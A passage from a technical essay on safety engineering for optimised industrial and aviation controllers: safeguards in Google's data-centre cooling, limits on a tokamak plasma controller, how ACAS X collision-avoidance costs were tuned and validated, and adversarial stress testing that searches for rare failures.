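Here $r$ and $d$ run over the relationships and the recorded moments, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average, and $\text{norm}_r$ puts different quantities on a common scale. Suppose engineers expect that switching off a surplus chiller will save 40 kilowatts, and the norm is 20. A model that predicts no change scores 2, and one that predicts a saving of 35 kilowatts scores 0.25. This score became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

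An average can hide one serious error. If a model has an error score of 0.1 on 29 relationships and 3 on another, its average is about 0.2, so it looks better than a model that scores 0.3 on all thirty. Using the average may be acceptable when the aim is to save energy. A plant that relied on such tests for safety would need a separate pass mark for each relationship that affects a dangerous limit.

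To fix the model, the team cut its inputs from 176 sensor readings to 50 and gave each group of predictions its own selection of inputs. The ordinary prediction error sometimes rose, but they accepted this because the model now responded to actions. The model still failed to learn how the number of pumps in the second loop affected energy use. They solved this by training only on data from days when the learned controller was running, even though they had about ten times as much data from the ordinary controller.

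The fault was in the data and the model, not in the reward. Hospital researchers have the same gap in their data when doctors rarely vary a treatment, but they cannot fill it by trying the alternatives for a day. Luo and colleagues do not say whether any of the faulty versions controlled a live plant. The trials were too short to compare versions with and without each repair, so nobody knows how much each repair helped.

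### Sensors that drifted or used the wrong units

In the first site's data, the team and Trane found gaps, physically impossible values, sudden jumps and sensors stuck on one reading. Some sensors also used different units from the limits, which can disable a limit. For example, if an upper limit of 45 is in degrees Fahrenheit but the sensor reports Celsius, water at 20 °C (68 °F) passes because the system compares 20 with 45.

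The team turned these findings into a checklist, which made work at the second site much quicker. Similar faults appeared while the controller was running. Automatic checks detected many of them. People found others only by watching the controller closely or after the plant had gone back to the ordinary controller, and by then the faults had already affected control of an occupied building.

Temperature sensors also drifted. When only one chiller is running, the sensor at its outlet and the sensor on the shared supply pipe should show nearly the same temperature, so engineers can compare the two. In one case the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the shared one. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the shared sensor's reading to exactly the 45 °F limit.

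Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, because a setting of 45 °F would have made the water colder than necessary. They are right if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one. But if the shared sensor was reading 2 °F too low, the water was really at 47 °F, and the controller broke the limit without recording it. The program could compensate for the chiller's sensor only by relying on the shared sensor, so somebody has to check the shared sensor independently.

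### Safeguards in Google's data centres

The cooling trials built on earlier work in Google's own data centres. From 2016 a program recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. The operators found this took too much effort and asked whether the program could get similar savings without them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that a new version was controlling the cooling directly by August 2018.

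They list eight safeguards. The program, which runs in the cloud, discards actions whose results it predicts with low confidence and checks the rest against limits the operators wrote. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. This second check can stop a bad instruction even if the cloud program is faulty, but it cannot help if both sets of limits omit the same danger. The cloud program and the data centre also stay in constant communication.

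Once the controller is running, the system monitors the limits continuously and leaves AI control automatically if the controller breaks one. Fixed rules serve as a backup, and operators can switch to them at any time. The handover is gradual because a sudden change of settings could disturb the plant.

Google also restricted the controller to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, even though this reduced the savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The improvement in cooling efficiency still grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. These figures compare the controller with past performance, which is weaker evidence than the alternate-day tests. Gamble and Gao do not describe any case where a safeguard stopped a bad action, so we cannot tell from their account how well the safeguards work.

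It is also unclear whether this system counts as reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to reinforcement learning. Rawat does not count the system as confirmed without a public primary source that rules out predictive control. In predictive control, a program uses a model to forecast the results of different actions, carries out the best one, and repeats the calculation at the next step.

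The labels "model-predictive control" and "reinforcement learning" overlap. Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018), in *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*, describe their control of temperature and airflow on a server floor as reinforcement learning. The label matters for counting deployments but makes little difference to the safety checks. If a program minimises energy use according to its own predictions, someone has to check both the predictions and the limits under either label.

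### A fusion device and a chemical plant

Engineers who train a controller in a simulator have to keep it away from conditions that the simulator models inaccurately. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) did this for TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland, in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas. Their controller operated 19 magnetic coils and acted 10,000 times a second, too fast for a person to approve each action. Its reward measured how closely the plasma matched targets for properties such as position, shape and current.

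The researchers knew that their simulator represented the plasma poorly in some regions, where a policy could have learned to rely on behaviour that real plasma does not show. They therefore used the reward to discourage the policy from entering those regions, and stopped the simulation when it reached specified conditions. The stops also enforced operating limits, including a maximum current in the coils. As in the insulin simulations, the reward included a penalty for undesired endings.

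The cooling controller tested every action against its limits during live operation, whereas the tokamak policy learned to stay within its limits during training and has no such test in the finished network. On the real device, an ordinary controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the learned policy at a set time. In the first experiment, the policy kept the plasma's boundary within a typical error of 0.75 centimetres, against a target of 2 centimetres. The restrictions are a sensible precaution against a known fault in the model, but their effect on safety has not been measured, because Degrave and colleagues do not report what a policy trained without them would have done.

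After the simulator stage, engineers at the chemical plant in Yokkaichi ran two more checks before letting the trained controller operate the live column's valves. They first ran it on past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, then gave it live data and checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold, and the companies planned how to respond if the controller malfunctioned.

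These steps let operators object before a bad instruction could reach a valve. Yokogawa does not say whether any operator objected, or whether the engineers changed anything in response. In Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which helped to develop the algorithm, says that designing the reward function is the key to reinforcement learning, and he recommends building knowledge of process control into it. The cooling team instead kept the reward simple and put the engineers' knowledge into limits and tests. This approach is easier for outsiders to check, because they can compare a written limit with a sensor reading.

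### Official guidance for industrial operators

Official guidance now recommends several of the same measures. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies across seven countries, covers the use of AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. It advises operators to test AI systems for effects on safety, keep validating them, and make sure every process can return to conventional automation or manual control.

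The guidance warns that a model can become less accurate when a production process changes. The cooling plants had this problem whenever someone recalibrated a sensor or cleaned a heat exchanger. CISA also notes that rare situations affecting safety are difficult to capture in data, and that doing so requires operators' expertise. Staff should learn to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. Such a check could have shown which of the two water sensors was wrong.

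Manual control is a useful fallback only if operators still know how to do it, and CISA warns that they can lose the skill by relying on AI. This matters at Yokkaichi, where experienced staff used to set the valves by hand. ENEOS Materials has described the retirement of such staff as a challenge for the industry.

CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The cooling, plasma and chemical controllers are not language models, but they all acted without a person approving each action. At the cooling sites, people supervised the controller and could switch it off.

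The guidance says less about what a controller is trained to maximise. Its table of AI risks, which it describes as incomplete, includes poor data, inaccurate models and false alarms, but not an objective that leaves out a harm. One of its examples is a fictional system that predicts when a generator will need maintenance. The example measures success by less downtime, lower maintenance costs and more effective equipment. The only risk it names is replacing equipment too early, although a missed fault could let the generator fail with people nearby.

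## How pilots and air traffic specialists reshaped the costs in collision avoidance

The developers of ACAS X, the successor to the airliner collision warning system TCAS, put much of their experts' knowledge into the reward. ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks likely, orders the pilot to climb, descend, level off or stay within a vertical speed limit. These orders are officially called resolution advisories. The developers call the reward a cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed, so the best policy has the lowest expected total cost.

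The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began the research in 2009, partly because TCAS had become hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that TCAS version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

### A policy stored as a table

A computer works out the ACAS X policy in advance and stores it as a table of costs. For vertical orders, a state consists of the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the previous order, and the time left until the aircraft are close horizontally. The designers also supply the probabilities of moving between states, assuming that the other aircraft accelerates at random and that pilots take a varying time to respond. These parts make up a Markov decision process,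 a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

The computer solves the problem by dynamic programming, working backwards from zero seconds, when being at nearly the same altitude carries a large cost. For each state, the table stores the expected cost of every possible order and of giving no order.

Suppose a near mid-air collision costs 1,000 and an order to the pilot costs 5. If the chance of a near mid-air collision is 10 percent without an order and 2 percent with an order to climb, the expected cost is 100 without the order and 25 with it, so the system orders a climb. If the chances are 0.2 and 0.1 percent, the expected costs are 2 and 6, so it gives no order.

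In flight, the sensors cannot measure the state exactly, so about once a second the system lists several possible states with a probability for each. It then averages the costs in the table for each action, weighted by those probabilities, and chooses the action with the lowest average cost.

ACAS X is the best-documented case of an optimised reward that has reached aviation standards, although its policy is calculated rather than learned. Its developers published the faults of early versions and the changes to the costs that fixed them, and the standard includes program code.

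### What the cost function charges for

The table combines the costs that Holland and colleagues describe with the "online" costs that Katz and colleagues describe, which the system adds during flight.

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | Large |
| Starting an order | Smaller; raised during tuning |
| Strengthening an order, or changing to another | Smaller |
| Reversing an order, for example from climb to descend | Raised during tuning; infinite after the first reversal |
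| Gap between the ordered vertical speed and the present one | Added during tuning |
| Ending an order | A small reward |
| Ordering a descent near the ground | Online cost |
| Ordering a direction that conflicts with the other aircraft's order | Large online cost |

Most of these are penalties, but the infinite cost works as a constraint even though it sits inside the cost function.

Penalizing orders to pilots can have odd results. In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, the best policy in some situations just before a collision is to do nothing, because neither climbing nor descending would prevent it any more. A pilot might still want a warning, but the example includes no separate reward for giving one.

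### Near misses as a proxy for collisions

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. It is a proxy for an actual collision, and Katz and colleagues estimate that less than one in ten such events is one. It is convenient because near misses are more common than collisions, and a simulator can treat each aircraft as a point without modelling its shape.

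The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 5 percent means that for every 100 near mid-air collisions without the system, there would be 5 with it.

The limit is abrupt, so when one aircraft passes directly over another, a vertical gap of 90 feet counts as a failure and one of 110 feet as a success. Two systems with the same number of near mid-air collisions could also have different numbers of actual collisions, if one of them leaves the aircraft closer together.

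The measure also doesn't count injuries from the manoeuvre itself. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes a near-collision over Japan in 2001 in which both crews swerved at the last moment, and the abrupt manoeuvres injured 100 people on one of the aircraft. The crews were steering by sight then, not obeying TCAS, but an automatic order can also require a sharp change of path. The penalties for strong or reversed orders therefore guard against possible injury as well as annoyance.

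### Why the first versions gave too many climb and descend orders

Holland and colleagues tuned the costs for fifteen months and produced nine versions. Holland, a commercial pilot and flight instructor, led the operational evaluation, and Olson had flown for the US Air Force for 22 years.

The team tested each version of ACAS X by simulating it and TCAS in the same encounters. To measure safety, they generated millions of artificial encounters from a model based on nine months of US radar data. To measure disruption and likely acceptance by pilots, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. They then listed the deficiencies, ranked the changes they wanted, and looked for the cost terms responsible. If no existing term could produce a change, they added one.

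All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS by the overall risk ratio, so a team that looked only at this number might have stopped after the first. In the replayed encounters, however, the first three versions gave more orders to climb or descend than TCAS did, though fewer orders overall. Orders to climb or descend are the most disruptive because the pilot has to change altitude. An order to level off usually disrupts less, since the pilot often intended to level off anyway.

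The team raised the general cost of giving an order and added a cost for the gap between the ordered vertical speed and the current one. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute. Levelling off changes its vertical speed by 1,000 feet per minute, and climbing at 1,500 changes it by 2,500. If both orders cost the same, the computer will order the climb even when it is only very slightly safer. If each 1,000 feet per minute of change costs 1 and a near mid-air collision costs 1,000, the climb costs 1.5 more than levelling off. The climb is then worth ordering only if it lowers the chance of a near mid-air collision by at least 0.15 percentage points more than levelling off does.

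Over the next six versions, milder orders replaced many of the climbs and descents. These versions were still safer than TCAS by the main measure, so the original fault was one of nuisance. It arose because the reward penalized disruption too little. The team found the fault in simulation, before anyone flew with the system.

### Ten reversals in 21 seconds

The first version also reversed its orders nearly five times as often as TCAS, which was dangerous as well as annoying. In one replayed encounter it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the encounter. A real crew would have heard one contradictory instruction after another. This fault did not show in the version's average risk ratio, which was good.

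Many of the reversals followed crossing orders, which send an aircraft through the other's altitude. Crossing can be the safest course when two aircraft are closing fast vertically, but pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them. The first version gave 54 percent more crossing orders than TCAS and often reversed them when crossing no longer looked best.

The reviewers could not inspect every encounter, but they examined hundreds over the nine versions. They accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first order and created a new danger. Otherwise, the first order should have been different. When they found bad behaviour in one encounter, they described it in general terms and had a program search for it in the rest. The reviewers of the rebuilt AI Clinician likewise used individual patients to decide what to measure across all the records.

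To repair the fault, the team raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for every reversal after the first. The policy can therefore no longer order a second reversal, even if the other aircraft changes course again and a second reversal might be safest. TCAS similarly allows only one reversal in response to a change in the aircraft's paths.

Policy charts, which show the order each system would give at every combination of altitude and time, helped explain some of the results. When two level aircraft approach head-on, 500 feet apart in altitude, TCAS always gives an order and the tuned ACAS X gives none. This matters because 51 percent of recorded TCAS orders in US terminal areas occurred during visual procedures that keep aircraft 500 feet apart vertically.

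### The figures after tuning

The table compares the ninth version with TCAS. Induced near mid-air collisions are those that would not have happened without the system.

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% | 59% lower |
| Part from induced near mid-air collisions | 1.62% | 0.81% | 50% lower |
| Part from unresolved near mid-air collisions | 1.90% | 0.67% | About 65% lower |
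| All orders | | | 59% fewer |
| Disruptive orders | | | 28% fewer |
| Crossing orders | | | 53% fewer |
| Reversals | | | 65% fewer |
| Strengthened orders | | | 6% more |

For every 10,000 near mid-air collisions without any system, there would be 360 with TCAS and 148 with ACAS X. About 81 of the 148 would be induced by ACAS X itself. (The two parts for TCAS add up to 3.52 percent, so one of the published figures may be slightly wrong.)

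Holland and colleagues report a 59 percent reduction in orders in their abstract and summary table, but 50 percent in the text of their results. The higher figure fits their other numbers better. They report reductions of 62 percent for major airlines, 64 percent for regional airlines and 52 percent for business jets, so if those groups cover all the orders, the overall reduction must lie between 52 and 64 percent. For reversals, they report 68 percent in the text and 65 percent in the summary table.

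The replayed encounters also favour ACAS X somewhat. They came from a programme that monitors TCAS orders, so they would include few situations in which only ACAS X gives an order. A fairer comparison would include encounters in which either system gives an order.

The team had required ACAS X to equal or beat TCAS on every measure, but ACAS X strengthened its orders slightly more often. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the mildest order that should be safe and strengthens it if necessary, while TCAS often starts with a climb or descent and then weakens it. In the replayed encounters, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

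### How stakeholders can set the balance

Issuing fewer orders can reduce safety if some of the missing ones were needed. But EUROCONTROL warns that crews may start to ignore orders if too many are unnecessary, which could make flying more dangerous even if the policy stays the same. In the US recordings, more than 80 percent of TCAS orders came during normal operations.

Someone has to decide how many unnecessary orders to pilots are acceptable to prevent one near mid-air collision. The FAA, the European air traffic research programme SESAR, equipment makers and pilots' associations may all have different answers, and few people can express this judgement as a number.

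Katz and colleagues recommend preference elicitation, which infers the weights from easier choices. They cite a Bayesian version by Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer (2015). A Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible weights and updates their probabilities after each choice.

Suppose design A has a risk ratio of 1.5 percent and gives 40,000 orders in a set of test encounters, while design B has a risk ratio of 1.6 percent and gives 30,000. An expert who prefers B thinks that avoiding 10,000 orders is worth at least 0.1 percentage points of risk ratio. The next question raises B's risk ratio to 1.8 percent and keeps its orders at 30,000. If the expert now prefers A, they think avoiding 10,000 orders is worth less than 0.3 points. Two answers have narrowed the range to between 0.1 and 0.3 points without the expert having to name a weight. Because real experts sometimes contradict themselves,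 the method treats each answer as evidence of their preferences rather than proof.

The fifteen-month tuning used the simpler rule of comparing each measure with TCAS. Neither safety nor the number of orders to pilots may get worse, so no one has to decide how much safety to give up for fewer orders. The rule assumes that TCAS already balanced the two acceptably.

Other groups outside the design team had a say in the trade-off later, while the standard was being written. Katz and colleagues explain that the design team regularly presented its results to two standards committees, one American and one European. Regulators, manufacturers, airlines and the unions of pilots and controllers took part, and the committees worked by consensus. The published accounts do not attribute particular cost changes to particular groups.

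### Faults found in flight and in the first products

The developers flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. The aircraft had to stay safely apart, so these flights could not show how ACAS X would handle a real near-collision. They did let the team check the simulator against reality and hear what pilots thought of the orders. They also exposed several performance problems that the team then had to address.

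ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, then flew in ordinary traffic across the United States for nine months in an operational evaluation. The evaluation led to changes in the traffic alerts, which point out a nearby aircraft without ordering a manoeuvre, and in the algorithms that track other aircraft. The tracking faults were outside the cost function, so changing the costs would not have been the right way to fix them. These faults came to light with people on board and in the surrounding traffic, though Katz and colleagues do not describe any of them as dangerous.

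Real crews can also reveal problems that do not occur with simulated pilots. An older version of TCAS announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly. Some pilots did the opposite, which made the situation more dangerous. EUROCONTROL cites a study that found 15 such responses in French airspace in 2004 and 2005. The instruction was correct but unclearly worded, so version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off".

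EUROCAE, the European standards body, published its standard for ACAS Xa in October 2018. Manufacturers' first attempts to build the system exposed further errors, and EUROCAE corrected requirements and tests in *ED-256 Ch. 1*, published in September 2019. It added more changes at the request of the American and European regulators after a public consultation. EUROCAE did not say in its announcement whether any of the errors could have endangered an aircraft. According to its version history, it published a revised standard in June 2023. Researchers have also used automated failure search and mathematical proof on ACAS X.

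### Europe checks the revised version

A policy tuned mostly on American traffic might work less well elsewhere. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares a revised ACAS Xa with TCAS in simulated European encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The encounter model came from more than 12 million flight hours of radar data. If a recorded pilot had received a TCAS order, the analysts removed its effect from the flight path so that both systems started with an encounter unaltered by TCAS.

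When pilots obeyed the system's orders, the safety benefit of ACAS Xa was 16 to 24 percent greater than that of TCAS. When one pilot did not obey, it was about 47 percent greater. The second case is important because pilots do sometimes disobey, as happened over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. One crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS order to climb. The other crew obeyed a TCAS order to descend, and the collision killed 71 people.

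The gain of 16 to 24 percent is well below the 59 percent reduction in the American tuning study, which used a different encounter model and an earlier version. Safety improved in both cases, but the size of the gain depends on the traffic and on the assumptions about pilots.

The reduction in orders was about 60 percent, close to the American figure. EUROCONTROL's set of real radar encounters included any in which either system would have given an order. This makes it less likely that the American reduction came mainly from how the encounters were selected.

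In the validation, TCAS was more effective than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and both pilots obeyed its instructions. EUROCONTROL calculated that this safety disadvantage was ten times smaller than the overall benefit of ACAS Xa.

ACAS Xa also gave an order in only 85 percent of very close encounters, compared with 97 percent for TCAS. In all the encounters where it gave no order, the aircraft were converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety. But a pilot who sees another aircraft pass very close and receives no order may lose confidence in the system, so EUROCONTROL recommended that training materials explain that these encounters can occur without an order.

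ACAS Xa would also give some pilots less time to prepare for an order. In encounters where only one aircraft had a collision avoidance system, ACAS Xa failed to give a traffic alert at least five seconds before an order in 104 cases, compared with 71 for TCAS. It also caused more altitude changes of over 300 feet. These could bring an aircraft close to a third one, but EUROCONTROL expected this to trigger another order only rarely.

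EUROCONTROL judged the revised system acceptable for European operations and recommended monitoring it in service. Its encounter model represented traffic from 2015 and 2016, plus one day in 2018, so later changes in routes or aircraft could produce situations the simulations did not include.

### Livelock in the drone variant

ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, can order turns as well as climbs and descents. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre found that it could enter livelock, a term from computing, in which two aircraft would keep manoeuvring in response to each other without resolving the conflict.

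A count of near mid-air collisions could miss livelock, because the count is zero if two drones keep turning but stay 1,000 feet apart. A simulation that stops soon after the expected moment of closest approach could miss it too. Livelock is at least a serious operational fault, since the drones cannot continue their flights, and it becomes a safety fault if they run low on fuel or stray towards other traffic. Testers can look for it by running encounters for longer and recording whether both aircraft return to their routes.

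Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs and descents. To separate vertically, one aircraft should go up and the other down. Two aircraft that meet head-on should turn the same way, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. Katz and colleagues note that the best choice is less clear when the flight paths cross. The designers of ACAS Xu therefore computed a separate table for coordinating turns.

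### Accepted by regulators, but slow to reach aircraft

*Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* added ACAS Xa to the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards from November 2022. In Europe, a regulation from the European Commission (2025) has allowed large passenger aircraft to carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS version 7.1 since March 2025. The approval does not extend to every variant in the ACAS X family. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, describes ACAS Xa as the only variant shown to be equivalent to TCAS 7.1 in European airspace.

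Airlines could not necessarily buy the equipment after the approval. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL reported that some components still needed approval, supplies were uncertain, and nobody knew when the first equipped aircraft would operate in Europe. In early 2026, American accident investigators were still recommending a move to ACAS X on new and existing aircraft, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) by ALPA, the North American airline pilots' union.

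That recommendation followed the January 2025 collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter over Washington. The helicopter had no integrated traffic warning system. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* explains that the jet's TCAS worked as designed, but its altitude limits prevented it from ordering a manoeuvre. These limits prevent unwanted or hazardous orders near the ground, but they also remove protection there. Replacing the jet's TCAS with ACAS X would not automatically solve this, because someone still has to choose the limits.

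The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) also simulated the accident helicopter with a development version of ACAS Xr, the helicopter variant. In the simulations, ACAS Xr cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than half, even with the jet's altitude limits unchanged. ACAS Xr was still under development in January 2026. The NTSB later objected that a bill in the House of Representatives would only require the FAA to study whether lower altitude limits for ACAS Xa were feasible.

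*Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that House and Senate negotiators agreed in November 2026 on requirements for ADS-B In, which lets an aircraft receive the positions that others broadcast. ACAS X can use these broadcasts, but an aircraft can have ADS-B In without ACAS X, and the receiver alone does not select an avoiding manoeuvre.

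## Automated search for situations in which a controller fails

While tuning the collision avoidance system ACAS X, the developers simulated millions of encounters drawn at random from a model of air traffic. Random sampling shows how a controller usually behaves, but it finds rare failures slowly. Adversarial testing instead uses a program that searches for them.

### Why random simulation misses rare failures

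Katz and colleagues note that if a near mid-air collision has a probability of one in a billion, engineers must simulate billions of encounters to estimate that probability reliably. Three billion encounters would give them a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one near mid-air collision. To reduce the standard error to 10 percent of the estimate, they would need to see about 100 such collisions, which would take about 100 billion encounters.

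Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur, then weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose sharp late turns occur in one encounter in 1,000, and the engineers put them in half of the simulated ones. Each failure that follows such a turn counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, of a failure. Researchers use the same kind of weight to evaluate treatment policies from old records. It is hard to know which encounters to favour. If the engineers favour turns but most failures come from climbs, the estimate may be worse than one from random simulation. The cross-entropy method adjusts the choice over several rounds of simulation.

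### A second learner that tries to cause a failure

Importance sampling estimates how often a controller fails, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest way it can fail. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, introduced the method. It places the controller in a simulator and trains a second program to work against it. This second learner chooses the disturbances, which can be anything random in the surroundings, such as wind, sensor errors, a pilot's delay or the movements of another aircraft. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give its reward as

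$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at each earlier step}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is the miss distance (how close the aircraft came to each other), and $p(x\mid s)$ is the likelihood of disturbance $x$ in state $s$.

The miss distance guides the learner towards a failure before it has found one. If $d$ is in feet, a run that misses by 200 feet scores 100 points more than one that misses by 300. The logarithms give likelier failures a higher score. A collision that needs three manoeuvres, each with a probability of 1 in 100, loses 13.8 points, while one that needs a single such manoeuvre loses 4.6.

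The tester's reward must be designed as carefully as the controller's. Suppose the bonus is zero and someone enters the miss distance in miles. A harmless pass at one mile then loses 1 point, while the unusual manoeuvre that would cause a collision loses 4.6, so the learner learns to produce the harmless pass. Lee and colleagues therefore require a large enough difference between the bonus and the miss penalty.

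### Searching with random seeds

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, so the testers could not read or set its internal state. Instead, they controlled the simulator's random number generator. A number called the seed fixes every random choice in a simulation step. The search can return to any moment in an encounter by replaying the same seeds from the start, then try different seeds from there.

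The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of the seed sequences it has tried. At each point it has visited before, it either adds a new seed or repeats the one with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

where $Q(s,x)$ is the average reward that followed seed $x$ at point $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to that point, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the search has tried that seed there. The second term favours seeds with few trials, and $c$ sets how strongly. When the search reaches a new point, it adds the point to the tree, finishes the encounter with random seeds, and updates the averages along the way.

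There are too many seeds to try each one more than once, so the method limits how many it considers at each point. With the settings for ACAS X, it could consider about 25 seeds at a point it had visited 100 times. The search ran each two-aircraft encounter 2,000 times and kept the run with the highest total reward.

### What the search found in ACAS X

In these tests the learner controlled only how the pilots intended to fly. The simulated pilots always obeyed orders after a fixed delay of five seconds for the first order and three for later ones, and the sensors had no errors. The method could also vary the delays and sensor errors, but it was not used that way in these experiments.

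Lee and colleagues found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. These are not failure rates, because the testers started the aircraft on courses likely to bring them together and the learner then searched for ways to make a collision more likely. The other encounters were not necessarily safe, since the search may have missed a failure. But random simulation, given the same computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters, found no near mid-air collisions.

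The testers sorted the failures by hand. The table shows the main kinds.

| Kind of failure | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing during the delay | The aircraft swapped altitudes after an order but before the pilot responded, so obeying brought them together | Depends on exact timing and usually on other factors too |
| Fast turn and fast descent | One aircraft turned sharply while the other descended quickly | Very rare in operation |
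| Flying against the order | A pilot did the opposite during the delay, then obeyed | Very rare; ACAS X resolved most such cases |
| Sudden late manoeuvre | An aircraft in level flight accelerated towards the other just before they passed | Too late for any order to help |
| Conflicting messages among three aircraft | All three followed the same climb rate and gained no vertical separation | Very rare but important |
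| Too little room | One aircraft was caught between two others | May have no solution |

The sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than the simulator predicts, because it does not include the traffic alerts that warn real pilots of nearby aircraft. The designers could guard against these manoeuvres by making the system order pilots to act earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary orders.

The three-aircraft failure comes from how the aircraft coordinate, not from the cost function. Pairs of aircraft exchange messages to decide which one climbs and which one descends. An aircraft that gets conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go round it, but in the failures all three got conflicting messages. When Lee and colleagues reported this, they learned that the developers already knew of the problem and that the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

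The search exposed dangerous behaviour in simulation before ACAS X entered service, and the results became part of the system's certification case. Lee and colleagues do not describe any completed design change that followed from them.

### Sorting hundreds of failures into readable groups

People can sort 18 failures by hand, but not hundreds. *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (2017) describes a program that sorted 10,000 simulated encounters from the stress testing of a later ACAS X prototype. Of these encounters, 863 ended in a near mid-air collision. Each record had 77 readings per second for 50 seconds. The program built a decision tree from short rules about what happened over time, such as (to invent an example) "at some point, one aircraft climbs faster than 50 feet per second".

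One of the resulting trees had 16 groups, six of which contained near mid-air collisions. In one of those six groups, the aircraft crossed safely in altitude, and ACAS X gave no order because they seemed to be moving apart, but they then turned back towards each other. A developer can use such a group to consider whether ACAS X should wait longer after a crossing before treating the danger as over.

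The trees classified about 96 percent of test encounters correctly, but always predicting "no near mid-air collision" would be right about 91 percent of the time. The groups are best treated as suggestions for engineers to examine. The paper reports that the results informed the development of ACAS X, but again doesn't name a change.

### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

A regulator deciding whether to replace TCAS needs to know where the new system fails and the old one does not. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. At the end of an encounter the learner received

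$$R_E(e_1-e_2)-(1-e_1)\,d_1+(1-e_2)\,d_2$$

where $e_1$ is 1 if ACAS X had a near mid-air collision and 0 if not, $d_1$ is its miss distance, and $e_2$ and $d_2$ are the same for TCAS. The learner therefore scored highest when ACAS X failed and TCAS kept the aircraft far apart. As before, it also received more for likely events.

The team searched from 2,700 starting positions, spending three hours on each with a single processor, and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 ended in a near mid-air collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When the team reversed the roles, 39 runs ended in a near mid-air collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X. Runs from the same starting position can be very similar, so it is fairer to compare the number of starting positions that led to failures. The ACAS X failures came from 10 starting positions and the TCAS failures from 22.

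Both counts favour ACAS X, but they do not measure how much safer it is. The two encounters are identical only until the systems give different orders. After that, the same seed can produce different manoeuvres in the two simulators, so the simulated pilots may account for part of any difference in outcome.

In one failure, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X ordered both to level off, but too late for them to do so before they crossed. It then strengthened its orders in the same directions, which brought the aircraft back together. With TCAS in the same encounter, no order was given and the aircraft passed safely. In other encounters where ACAS X failed, TCAS resolved the conflict by giving its orders earlier. ACAS X's designers had accepted later orders in exchange for fewer unnecessary ones, and the search found encounters where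 that choice does harm.

Experts also steered the search. The ACAS X team already knew that a pilot who accelerates hard against an order can cause a near mid-air collision, and wanted to find other causes. The testers therefore added a large penalty for runs in which a pilot did so. This saved computing time, but as a result the comparison revealed little about pilots disobeying orders, a factor in the Überlingen collision. Testers have to cover that case separately, as EUROCONTROL did in its later validation.

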